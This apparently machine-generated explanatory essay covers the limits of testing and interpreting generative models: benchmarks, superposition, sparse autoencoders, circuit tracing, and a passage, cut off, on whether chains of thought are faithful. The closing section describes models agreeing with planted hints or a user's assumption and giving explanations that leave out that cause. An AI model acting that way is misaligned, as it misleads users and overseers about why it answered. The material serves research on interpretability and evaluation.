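# Why generative AI is hard to explain and hard to test

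## What does it mean to explain or to test a generative model?

A generative model is a computer system that produces text, images or actions by repeatedly drawing from a probability distribution over what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on generative models of language, as do agents that write software or shop online. Engineers train such a model on examples instead of writing the rules by which it works. The result is a very long list of numbers, and nobody planned in detail how those numbers produce useful results.

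Anyone who wants to know what a generative model will do can try to explain it or test it. Explaining a model means finding an account of its internal computation that is good enough to predict its behaviour on inputs nobody has tried. Testing it means setting it tasks, scoring its answers, and using the results to infer how it will do on other tasks. Testing is much more common because the inner workings of large models remain poorly understood.

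### How a model produces an answer

To process the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman", software first splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, and the new vectors the model computes at each layer are called its activations. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) describes this path as a kind of shared memory, the "residual stream", to which each layer adds something without erasing what is already there. Attention layers move information between positions in the text, so the vector for "Feynman" can include information from the "Richard" before it. Between the attention layers are layers called MLPs, which transform the vector at each position separately and seem to do much of the more abstract processing.

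A layer transforms its input using weights, the numbers that set how strongly each element of the network affects the next. A large model has billions of weights. Unlike the activations, they stay the same from one prompt to the next.

At the top of the stack the model turns the final vector into one score, a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A standard formula converts the logits $z_i$ into probabilities:

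$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $T$ is the temperature, which whoever runs the model can set. If there were only two possible tokens, with logits of 2 and 1, a temperature of 1 would give them probabilities of 73% and 27%. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 would change these to 88% and 12%, and at 0 the software takes the top token. The software picks one token, appends it to the text, and runs the computation again for the next, so a 1,000-token answer takes 1,000 rounds. Models that "reason" use the same loop to write intermediate text, called a chain of thought, before they answer.

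### Why the same prompt can give different answers

A model gives different answers to the same prompt mostly because of the random draw. At temperature 0 there is no draw, so one would expect the same answer every time, but in practice users don't get it. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, reports that 1,000 runs of the Feynman prompt at temperature 0 on a large Qwen model produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". Each new token becomes part of the input for the next, so once two texts differ, they tend to keep differing.

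The cause was how busy the server was. Computers round as they add, so the order of addition matters. In ordinary floating-point arithmetic, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch changes the order in which the chips add numbers. This shifts the logits slightly, which is enough to change which token is chosen when two are almost tied.

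Thinking Machines rewrote the relevant routines so that batch size no longer affected the results, and all 1,000 answers came out identical. The new routines were slower, taking 42 seconds instead of 26 to handle 1,000 requests in a trial on a smaller model. So this part of the variation is an engineering choice that providers could reverse. Doing so would make answers repeatable but no more correct, and a user who reworded the question could still get a different answer.

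### Trained, not specified

A specification states what a program must do. A sorting routine, for example, must return the same items in ascending order. Other people can check the code against the specification line by line, and sometimes prove that the code meets it for every possible input. Plenty of ordinary software has a poor specification or none, but someone could write one.

During training, the model produces an output, and an algorithm measures how far it falls short of a target and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the shortfall. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes pre-training as repeating this process over billions or trillions of examples. Post-training then rewards outputs that people prefer, or answers that software can verify. No one writes down the correct output for every prompt at any stage, and most prompts, such as "summarise this contract",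 have no single correct output.

Developers do have aims, and the same report describes them alternating between further training and tests until the results meet their specifications, so they check the model against those aims by testing it. No line in the weights corresponds to a line in the developer's specifications, so when a model gives a false birthplace, nobody can open the file and find the faulty instruction.

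### Two senses of "black box"

People often call generative models black boxes, a term with two different meanings. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) distinguishes a function too complicated for any human to comprehend from one that is proprietary.

Complexity makes a model hard to explain even with full access. Someone who has the weights can print every activation behind the Feynman answer and still be unable to say why "Queens" ranked above "New York City". The activations are unlabeled numbers, and they are harder to interpret because models store more features than they have dimensions, in overlapping directions (superposition).

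Outsiders who use a proprietary model send it text and get text back, but the company keeps the weights, and often the details of training, to itself. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that public knowledge of how most advanced models are developed and evaluated is limited, though it acknowledges that trade secrets sometimes make this necessary. *How the machine thinks*, an earlier article on opacity in machine learning, identifies technical illiteracy as another source of opacity, since people affected by a system may not understand it even when specialists do.

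Lack of access to a model and difficulty understanding it are separate problems with different remedies. A law can force a company to hand over a model's weights, but it cannot make them intelligible. The company's own engineers have full access and still have much the same trouble understanding the model as a hobbyist who has downloaded an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can obtain). A customer of a closed model has both problems.

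### How a benchmark works

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) lists the parts of a classic benchmark: a problem that defines what to predict, a dataset split into training and evaluation portions, a metric, and a public leaderboard. Its example is MNIST, a collection of small grey images of handwritten digits. The task is to name the digit in each image, and current methods get about 99.87% right. Benchmarks for language models usually have no training portion, since developers have already trained the model on other data.

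Each task is an item, and evaluators need a way to grade the model's response to it. For multiple choice, an answer key is enough. For code, the evaluator can run the program and see whether it passes a set of checks. Free text is harder to grade because the same correct answer can take many forms, and the best automatic tools for judging whether two sentences mean the same thing are themselves language models. Evaluators still often use a language model as the grader.

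Suppose a benchmark has 200 questions on contract law and the grader marks 190 answers correct. Write $\ell = 0$ for a right answer and $\ell = 1$ for a wrong one. The error of model $f$ over the $n$ items, each with question $x_i$ and correct answer $y_i$, is

$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), y_i) = \frac{10}{200} = 0.05$$

and the accuracy is one minus that, or 95%. This figure can answer two questions, which NIST's *New Report*, released by the US standards agency in February 2026, takes care to separate. Benchmark accuracy is performance on these 200 questions. Generalized accuracy is performance on the wider population of questions like them, and here the choice of items adds uncertainty. The usual standard error is the standard deviation of the marks divided by √n, in this case about 1.5 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 92% to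 98%. A rival with 187 correct answers would sit lower on the leaderboard, yet the two intervals overlap heavily. Near the ceiling of a test this happens all the time, a condition known as saturation.

Tests of agents also involve a scaffold, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act. An agent's score depends on both the model and the scaffold, so the same weights may score differently with a different scaffold. NAAIMES (2026), a best-practice document from an international network of AI institutes, lists scaffold design among the extra complications of testing agents. Even for simpler tests, consistent practices are "only beginning to emerge", according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*.

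This is a little surprising, since benchmarks have guided the field for decades. DARPA, the US defence research agency, had funded AI through years of grand promises and wanted a way to tell whether it was improving. According to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), DARPA's first speech-recognition benchmark dates to 1987, and state-of-the-art AI could not beat simple statistical methods on it. In 2012, a neural network named AlexNet won the ImageNet photo-labelling contest by about 11 percentage points, and much of the field turned to deep learning. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks* calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning" because researchers put test sets on the internet, contrary to statistical theory, which held that they should be locked away, and the field progressed anyway.

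### From "scored 95%" to "safe to rely on here"

Suppose a law firm reads that a model scored 95% on a contract-law benchmark and must decide whether to rely on it for contract work. The score justifies relying on the model only if the score is accurate, the test measures the ability it is named for, no failures that matter to the firm are lost in the average, and the firm's use resembles the test.

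Freiesleben and Zezulka give sufficient conditions for a test of accuracy: the items are independent of the model (so none were in its training data), they are drawn independently from one population, and there are enough of them. The answer key also has to be right. ImageNet gives each photograph a single label, but researchers estimate that about 20% of the images have several plausible labels.

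Whether a test measures the stated ability depends partly on the scoring rule. ImageNet's rule marked an answer correct if the right label appeared anywhere among five guesses. For a picture labelled "miniature schnauzer", the guesses "miniature schnauzer, tiger, pirate, shovel, fan" get full marks. The guesses "standard schnauzer, giant schnauzer, mailbox, street sign, Irish terrier" get none, though they would be sensible for a picture of a dog sitting in a street.

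*When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) raises a deeper difficulty, taken from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Every emerald examined so far is green. Every one is also "grue", a word that covers green things examined before some future date and blue things examined after it. The observations fit both descriptions, but the first implies that emeralds examined after that date will be green, and the second that they will be blue. In the same way, 190 right answers fit both "general legal reasoning" and "answering questions about a text supplied with the question". These descriptions imply different results only when a lawyer asks for a memo that needs a live search for current authority, so more questions of the old kind can't show which is right. A good explanation might, because someone who knew which computation produced the right answers would have grounds for preferring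 one description.

Averages can mislead even when the test is sound. NIST compared two sets of problems on which a group of language models averaged roughly 83%. One set had questions about small tables of data, and the other had questions about whether an argument was logically valid. Results on any given table question were fairly consistent, while results on a given logic question varied more between attempts. A user could learn which table questions to avoid, but that strategy works less well for the logic questions. Work that needs every attempt to succeed calls for another measure (pass^k). The law firm should also check what the ten wrong answers were about. If all ten concern indemnity clauses and the firm drafts little else, 95% overstates the model's accuracy on the firm's work.

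How well a test result predicts performance in use also depends on how closely the test resembles that use. Freiesleben and Zezulka report that when researchers rebuilt ImageNet's test set by following the original procedure, models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new set, although their ranking stayed the same. Rankings seem to carry over to new data better than absolute scores. That helps a buyer choose between two models, but it helps much less in judging whether the better one is good enough to rely on.

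A firm's work differs much more from the benchmark than a careful copy does. Reynolds lists four things that evaluators could measure: the model's benchmark answers, the output of a product built on the model, that output after a lawyer has reviewed it, and the consequences of using it. The benchmark score covers only the first. Some vendors advertised their legal-research tools as free of hallucinations (invented statements) because of the tools' design, but a later evaluation found hallucinations on more than 17% of queries. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term "evaluation gap" for the general pattern, in which test results before release do not reliably predict usefulness or risk afterwards.

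Nor is it enough to support each step separately. Reynolds puts the point in a formula, where $C_1$ and $C_2$ are inferences that someone presents as consecutive steps, $C_2 \circ C_1$ is the two run in sequence, and Warr means "has enough evidence for the purpose":

$$\mathrm{Warr}(C_1) \wedge \mathrm{Warr}(C_2) \not\Rightarrow \mathrm{Warr}(C_2 \circ C_1)$$

One study might show that a model on its own answers questions about supplied texts well, and another that lawyers produce sound memos with a product that includes search. Both concern "legal tasks", and both may be correct. But neither study's conclusion is the other's starting point, so they do not form a chain of evidence that could be judged by its weakest link. Reynolds concedes that existing validity theory has room for this point, and proposes checking whether two findings connect by comparing the object, population, conditions,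 outcome and period of each.

A firm that carefully tested the tool on its own cases, with its own lawyers checking the output, might have good reason to rely on it for similar work, even without considering the benchmark score. Few users can run such a trial for every task, and a trial leaves questions about the model's training that only the developer can answer.

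## Why can nobody read a model's behaviour from its weights?

Even a developer with full access to its own model can't read the model's behaviour off the weights. Interpretability researchers try to explain a model's behaviour from its internal computation. They would like to work through a neural network as a programmer works through code, by finding out what each of the smallest parts does, but with large language models they mostly can't tell what the individual parts do.

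### Neurons that respond to unrelated things

The smallest part of a model worth examining is a neuron, one unit in an MLP layer. It multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results, and outputs a number that is large when the sum is large and close to zero otherwise. Ideally, each neuron would represent one property of the input, or feature, such as being written in French or mentioning a dog. A researcher could then run a lot of text through the model, see which passages make a given neuron's output large, and label that neuron "dog" if those passages mention dogs.

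Elhage, Hume and colleagues report in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) that some neurons in the models they studied each respond to a single identifiable thing, but that such neurons seem to be rare in large language models. Neurons in those models are typically polysemantic, meaning they respond to several things with no obvious connection.

Part of the reason is that a model may represent more features than it has neurons, in which case the features can't each have a neuron of their own, as *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) points out. But neurons can be polysemantic, meaning that they respond to more than one feature, even when there are enough neurons for every feature. Suppose two features lie at right angles to each other, but each at 45 degrees to the axes defined by two neurons. Both neurons then respond to both features, although the features don't overlap.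 The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this case to show that a polysemantic neuron doesn't prove that a model has more features than neurons. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) cites work in which polysemantic neurons arose incidentally, from noise or from a penalty applied during training. Whatever the cause, researchers can't explain a model by giving each neuron one label, so they look for features in directions that span many neurons.

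### Three features in two dimensions

The smallest interesting case of superposition, in which features outnumber dimensions and their directions overlap, has three features, say red, green and blue, in a layer with two neurons. Each activation is then a point in a plane. The model can give each colour an arrow of length 1, with 120 degrees between any two:

$$w_1 = (1,\ 0), \quad w_2 = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2},\ \tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right), \quad w_3 = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2},\ -\tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right)$$

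The dot product of two arrows measures how much they overlap. It is 1 for an arrow with itself and −0.5 for any two different arrows here. To store the colours, the model adds up the arrows of those present, so that $h = f_1w_1 + f_2w_2 + f_3w_3$, where $f_i$ is 1 if colour $i$ is present and 0 if not. To read them back, it takes the dot product of $h$ with each arrow and replaces any negative result with zero. (That replacement is a standard operation in neural networks, the ReLU.)

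| Colours present | Stored point | Raw readings (red, green, blue) | Negatives cut to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| red | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| red and green | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| all three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

With one colour, the readout is exact. With two, it shows the right colours but at half strength, because the arrows interfere with each other. With all three, the arrows cancel out, so none of the colours can be read.

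This layer is hard to understand by looking at one neuron at a time. The first neuron's activation is $f_1 - 0.5f_2 - 0.5f_3$, so it goes up for red and down for green or blue. The second doesn't respond to red and moves in opposite directions for green and blue. No neuron represents green alone, even though the layer stores green well.

Overlapping arrows work well when features are sparse, meaning each one is usually absent. Suppose each colour is present in 1% of inputs, independently of the others. Two or more then appear together in only about 0.03% of inputs. The alternative is to give red and green a neuron each and drop blue, which causes an error whenever blue appears. The average squared error is about 0.00015 with overlapping arrows and about 0.01 with blue dropped, some 65 times as much. If each colour were present half the time, overlapping arrows would do worse, with an error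 of 0.56, compared with 0.25 for dropping blue and always guessing its average value.

Most properties of text are rare in this sense. A given sentence probably doesn't mention dogs, Texas or indemnity clauses, so training that reduces errors will tend to pack such features together. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to store five features of unequal importance in two dimensions and varied how often the features appeared. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) describes the same kind of toy model, in which the network stores more features as they become rarer. Setting small wrong readings to zero also helps. Shi and colleagues analyse two features stored in a single dimension. As the features become rarer, a readout with a ReLU recovers almost all of their variation, while no purely linear readout can recover more than half.

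For large models, superposition remains a hypothesis, since nobody has a list of their features to count. If it holds, a layer with 100 dimensions might store 3,200 features with about 20 active at once, and there are more than 10⁵¹ ways to choose 20 features from 3,200. Nobody could write down in advance what each pattern of activations means, so the only hope is to find the 3,200 feature directions and work out each pattern from those.

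### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a second, much simpler network trained to estimate those arrows from a large sample of the model's activations. Its encoder takes an activation vector $x$ from one layer and computes a much longer list of numbers, $z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\text{enc}}x + b^{\text{enc}})$. Each entry of $z$ is a latent, the autoencoder's candidate for a feature. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used 73,728 latents for Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, which is 32 times the 2,304 numbers in each of its activation vectors. Nearly all the latents should be zero on any one input.

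Each latent comes with a direction $d_j$ of its own, and together these directions form a dictionary. The autoencoder multiplies each direction by its latent and adds up the results to rebuild the original activation:

$$\hat{x} = \sum_j z_j d_j + b^{\text{dec}}$$

Training adjusts the encoder and the dictionary to make the following quantity small on average:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z\rVert_1\right]$$

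The left-hand term is the reconstruction error. The right-hand term is the sum of the latents, which penalises using many of them at once, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty's weight. Without the penalty, the autoencoder could just copy its input to its output (Grindrod, 2026, *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*), and nobody would learn anything from it. Some newer designs, such as TopK, instead keep only a fixed number of the largest latents.

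After training an autoencoder, researchers label each latent based on the passages that activate it most strongly. Early autoencoders on small models had latents for DNA sequences and legal terminology, and later work applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4. Grindrod describes a well-known demonstration in which researchers found a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge in Anthropic's Claude and pushed the model's activations in that direction until it talked only about the bridge and identified itself as the bridge. He adds that visible effects usually require a stronger push than the model would ever produce by itself, and that pushing often breaks the model.

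The training objective is flawed because it can reward a dictionary for adding an entry that combines two features, even though the model stores no such combined feature. When red and green are both present, the stored point is (0.5, 0.87). A dictionary with the three original arrows can rebuild this point by setting red and green to 1, for a penalty of 2λ. If the dictionary also has a fourth arrow, halfway between red and green, it can rebuild the point by setting only that latent to 1, which reduces the penalty to λ.

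### Do the features help with anything?

In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, who had worked extensively on sparse autoencoders, published mostly negative results about them. They reasoned that if the latents were close to the concepts a model uses, they should make some practical task easier. The task they chose was detecting prompts in which a user wants help with something harmful, including prompts with jailbreaks (text designed to get round a model's refusals). They trained their detectors on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 others, from different datasets and with jailbreaks not found in the training examples.

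The baseline was a linear probe, a weighted sum of the raw activations with weights fitted to labelled examples. It was nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar prompts. A detector that used one latent could not fit the training examples. With about 20 latents it fitted them and did well on similar prompts, but it was distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

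The latents did help in one way, by revealing that the harmful and harmless prompts differed in irrelevant formatting, such as ending in brackets. The team then cleaned up the data. The cleanup probably made the comparison harder for the autoencoders, because the linear probe might otherwise have relied on the brackets. Still, the team gave fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

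Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, objected that even a perfect decomposition of the activations might not produce better detectors. He thought the experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on a few sensible concepts, which isn't really a claim about autoencoders. One of the DeepMind researchers replied that people care about detecting harmful intent, and that such a wide gap suggests the autoencoder missed the right concepts or that "harmful intent" isn't one of them. The decision had also rested on several other failures. Marks's point makes poor detectors weaker evidence of bad features. But the team had also fitted a linear probe to the autoencoder's reconstructions instead of the raw activations, and it too did significantly worse on the unfamiliar prompts. A restriction to a few latents can't explain that result, so the autoencoder must have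 been losing information that the task needed.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, 2025) tried combining detectors based on autoencoders with ordinary ones. The autoencoder detectors sometimes did better on individual datasets, but no combination the team built consistently beat combinations of ordinary detectors alone. Simple methods also did about as well as autoencoders at finding misleading patterns in data, the task on which the DeepMind team had found autoencoders helpful.

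Korznikov and colleagues tested whether autoencoders find a model's features. They began with artificial activations generated from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 features active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, four kinds of autoencoder each accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activations, which would normally be considered a decent fit. Yet three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, almost all among the most common. TopK, the fourth, recovered 43%. When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, while another design, BatchTopK, recovered only 3 of the 3,200.

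Nobody knows the correct answers for a real model, so the same team compared trained autoencoders with versions in which random numbers replaced part of what the autoencoder should learn. They ran the usual tests on both. On whether a language model can predict, from a latent's description, which passages activate it, the partly random versions scored 0.87 and the trained ones 0.90. On picking out concepts, the scores were 0.69 and 0.72. On using latents to edit a fact, for example so that the model says Paris is in Japan but still says that people there speak French, they were 0.73 and 0.72.

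These figures are a bit less damning than they look. The closest matches in reconstruction and editing came from autoencoders whose directions started at random but could turn by up to about 37 degrees during training, which leaves some room for learning. When the directions were completely fixed, the editing score fell to around 0.6 and the share of variation explained fell from 0.85 to 0.58. Training therefore does contribute something, but the standard scores are poor evidence that it has found real features. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the scoring, not as a verdict on autoencoders.

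### Tracing an answer through the model

Even a correct list of features would not show how a model uses them. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) tried to trace this in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They used attribution graphs, which are diagrams of how features activate one another as the model produces a particular output.

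To draw one, the researchers first build a more readable stand-in for the model. While a sparse autoencoder reproduces the activations it receives, a transcoder learns to reproduce an MLP layer's output from its input, so it imitates a step of the computation. *Circuit Tracing*, a companion paper on the method, describes a transcoder that works across layers. The one for Haiku had 30 million features, which replaced the neurons in all the MLP layers. Because the imitation is imperfect, the researchers add "error nodes" for each prompt, which make up the difference between the stand-in and the real model but have no interpretation. They leave the attention layers alone and copy from the original model which positions in the text attend to which.

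They can then calculate how much each active feature contributes to each later feature and to the output. The full graph of these contributions is far too big to read, so the researchers prune connections that contribute little, and they group features with similar meanings by hand.

One of their prompts was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". The model might have memorised this sentence, or it might first identify Texas and then its capital. The graph showed both routes. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to favour "Austin", and features for Dallas also connected directly to "Austin".

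Since the graph describes the stand-in, it is only a hypothesis about Haiku. To test it, the researchers intervened in Haiku itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened too and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features that favour naming a capital, it gave answers that were not capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with the California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, it answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence for the two-step route, because we would not expect that answer if Haiku had simply memorised the Dallas sentence.

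More surprisingly, the researchers found that Haiku can plan a rhyme before it starts a line, even though it produces one token at a time. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Haiku wrote a second line that ended in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break. Changing the features there changed the ending, while the same change at other positions did nothing. The researchers found features for planned words in about half of the poems they examined, and could not tell whether Haiku doesn't plan in the others or their tool missed it.

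Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the method gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they describe come from that quarter. Even in those cases, the graphs capture a small part of what the model computes. The interventions are also weaker evidence than they seem, because the procedure guarantees some of the predicted effects on intermediate features. Agreement there can be trivial. The researchers give most weight to changes in the model's output, such as the change to Sacramento, which the procedure does not guarantee.

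### Reading activations as words

Labelling latents takes guesswork, and a method from July 2026 avoids it by using the model's own vocabulary. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, start from a simple measurement: if someone changes an activation slightly at one layer, how does the vector at the final layer change, at that position in the text and at every later one? On a single prompt the answer depends on what the model happens to be doing. So they average over positions and over 1,000 prompts, which leaves a general tendency:

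$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\ t' \ge t,\ \text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the vector at layer $\ell$ and position $t$. Multiplying an activation by $J_\ell$ and then applying the model's usual last step gives a score for every token. The highest-scoring tokens are the ones that activation tends to make the model say, now or later. This tool is called the Jacobian lens because a table of derivatives like $J_\ell$ is known as a Jacobian.

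Researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and "introspect deeply". The model output only the count. Along the way, the lens showed "halfway" and "done", which suggests that the model was tracking its progress. It also showed "thoughts" and "consciousness". The word "consciousness" is evidence about which words the model was disposed to use, and the researchers take no position on whether the model has experiences.

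At any moment, only a few of the directions that correspond to words are strongly active. The researchers use the term "J-space" for the activations that can be made by combining a few such directions. More importantly, when they suppressed the J-space, the model could still write fluently and parse its input, but it struggled with more complex reasoning. Anthropic's summary of the work gives the example of "France", which the model can hold in this space and use to recall the capital, the currency or the continent, depending on the question.

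The J-space seems to carry much of the multi-step reasoning that a user would want explained, but most of what the model represents lies outside it. The lens has no direction for a concept that takes several tokens to write unless researchers extend it, and its output is mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers. There are also more word directions than dimensions, so one activation can break down into words in many ways. The researchers therefore have to limit how many words a breakdown may use, and they admit the limit is somewhat arbitrary.

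### Why the explanations stay incomplete

All of these tools leave something out, and what they leave out may matter more than its size suggests. The best-scoring trained autoencoder mentioned above missed 15% of the variation in Gemma's activations. The DeepMind result suggests that some of that 15% was useful information rather than noise, and the artificial data suggest that rare features go missing first. People most need explanations for rare behaviour, because ordinary testing is unlikely to find it.

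Some features also don't fit the idea of one direction each. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, looked at how Mistral-7B, an open-weight model, represents the months. The activations form a ring in calendar order, and moving an activation around the ring changes which month the model predicts. A ring needs two dimensions. An autoencoder that describes each input with a single direction has to cover the ring with many separate arrows, each good for a small stretch of it. Dalili and Mahdavi prove a lower bound on how many. For a feature of dimension $d$, with at most $k < d$ directions active at once, the number grows at least in proportion to

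$$\left(\frac{t}{\varepsilon}\right)^{(d-k)/k}$$

where $t$ is the size of the activation and $\varepsilon$ is the permitted error. For the ring, with one direction at a time, halving the error doubles the bound.

If two directions can be active at once, geometry no longer requires splitting a feature that lies in a plane, since any point in a plane is a combination of two directions. But the usual sparsity penalty still favours extra directions, for the same reason that it favoured the merged "red and green" one. In Mistral-7B, the researchers picked out 77 latents that responded to month names, and the 12 most important carried only 28% of the activation. Their own method, which gives each feature a small subspace instead of a single direction, needed only 8 groups, and 2 of them carried 67%. The trade-off, in comparisons on GPT-2, was less accurate reconstruction.

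Splitting and merging are signs of a broader problem. Many different dictionaries can fit the same activations. Korznikov and colleagues note that mathematicians expected this, because the data don't determine a unique sparse dictionary without strong assumptions. They also list studies in which autoencoders gave different results depending on their settings and random starting point. An explanation was supposed to settle which description of a model is right when several fit its test results, as with Goodman's green and grue emeralds. But if two dictionaries fit the activations equally well, the same problem arises for descriptions of the model's internals.

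Interventions can narrow the choice. Shi and colleagues grade claims about a feature on a scale. A probe can support a claim near the bottom, that the activations contain certain information. To support the claim near the top that the feature explains behaviour, researchers must change the feature and measure what happens. The model may not use a latent even if the latent has an excellent description. Yet a successful intervention doesn't single out one explanation either. Several routes often run in parallel, as with Dallas and Austin, so confirming one doesn't rule out others. Smith and colleagues doubt whether a unique set of true concepts exists, and if it doesn't, no amount of checking could confirm that a dictionary had found it.

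Interpreting a model also takes a lot of computing and human time. Each autoencoder in the Korznikov study took about 12 hours to train on one high-end chip, for one layer of a small model. A new model has new weights, so researchers generally have to train or adapt the tools again. Anthropic estimates that a person needs a few hours to draw conclusions from an attribution graph, even for short prompts on which the method captures only a fraction of the computation. And because the method copies the attention patterns instead of explaining them, it can't show why a model attended to one part of a prompt rather than another.

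### How much can interpretability achieve?

Some researchers still aim to fully reverse engineer models. Sawant and Krejčí describe the goal as turning a network's learned parameters into algorithms or pseudocode that people can read. They say it depends on universality, the assumption that similar networks trained on similar data develop similar internal circuits. Without universality, researchers would have to work out each model from scratch.

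A complete account of a model could show that it contains no hidden rule that switches on under rare conditions, whereas finding one circuit shows only that the model sometimes works a certain way. Encouragingly, TopK recovered nearly every feature when the artificial data were simple enough, and swapping Haiku's Texas features for California ones had the predicted result. Lindsey and colleagues compare their tools to early microscopes, and argue that researchers can learn what to build next from where the tools fail. But TopK's recovery rate fell from 99.9% to 43% once some features were rarer than others, even though the data were built to match the theory. A complete account would require better methods, and real models would also have to resemble the theory fairly closely.

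Marks has lower expectations and thinks this is no great loss. He argues that if interpretability is ever going to be useful, a rough version should already be useful, and he doubts that a complete account would add much more. He sees most of the value in cases where people can't collect data that isolate the problem. His example is a system that guesses people's professions from their biographies and has learned to use gender as a clue. Researchers could remove the clue by finding the gender-related features and switching them off, without any examples labelled by gender. Deleting gendered words from the text later proved to work well too, which Marks concedes makes the demonstration less impressive. Another participant in the discussion asked whether such cases would arise in practice, since the effort spent on interpretability could go into collecting the missing data.

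The DeepMind team has reached a similar position, and still expects autoencoders to help in debugging puzzling behaviour and suggesting hypotheses. The evidence seems to support this position best. A feature can suggest an experiment even if it isn't one of the model's true concepts, and whether the experiment succeeds doesn't depend on the feature's label. But this claim is much weaker than the one that drew many people to the subject, and it offers little help to a user who wants to know that a model will never do something.

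Other researchers doubt that features, at least as single directions, are the right parts to look for. Their clearest evidence is the ring of months. Grindrod raises a philosophical doubt about whether features are basic units of meaning, so that "king" might be a combination of royal, masculine and leader. On a holistic view, a word instead gets its meaning from its relations to all the other words. He argues that language models still fit this view even after the discovery of millions of features, provided the features are countable. In reply to the geometric objection, *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* accepts that some features have more complicated shapes than a line, but notes that sparse methods can still pick out their local structure or find features with several dimensions. Lindsey and colleagues admit that their notion of a feature is "fuzzy" and still changing as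 the tools improve. Shi and colleagues describe methods that split the trained weights themselves into components, which a researcher who gave up on activation directions would probably try next.

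## Can a model explain itself?

Attribution graphs and sparse autoencoders need specialists with full access to a model, so most people who want to know why a model gave an answer ask it. A lawyer who gets an opinion on an indemnity clause can ask for the reasons, and will usually get several good ones in clear English. Many researchers also treat a model's written chain of thought as showing how the model works. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that of 1,000 recent papers that built chains of thought into a model or dataset, 244 treated them as a way to interpret the model, including 16 of the 42 medical papers.

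An explanation is plausible if readers find it convincing, and faithful if it names what caused the answer. Suppose the lawyer's question included the remark "I assume this clause is enforceable", and the model agreed because of that remark. If it then cites three principles of contract law and leaves the remark out, its explanation is plausible but unfaithful, even if the principles are correct. Finding the cause would require knowing what the model would have said without the remark, and the explanation can't show that.

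Training does much more to make explanations plausible than to make them faithful. Pre-training text is full of people explaining their decisions, so a model learns what, for example, a lawyer's reasons usually look like. In post-training, people reward the answers they prefer, but they can't see the model's computation, so they can't reward an explanation for matching it. Lindsey (2026) notes in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* that the training data also include examples of introspection, which a model can imitate without examining itself. Even a true self-description may come from imitation. For example, a model can correctly call itself a transformer (the standard design for language models) because it learned the phrase in training.

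### The hint experiment

Researchers can test faithfulness if they plant a cause themselves and then look for it in the explanation. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic did this in 2025 with two reasoning models, and Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the experiment with 12 open-weight ones. Young's procedure has four steps:

1. Give the model a multiple-choice question with four options and record its answer, say B.
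2. Give it the same question with a hint that points to a wrong option, say C. One hint is that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C.
3. Keep the case only if the answer changes from B to C.
4. Read the chain of thought from the second run and check whether it acknowledges the hint.

The faithfulness rate is the share of the kept cases that pass the last check:

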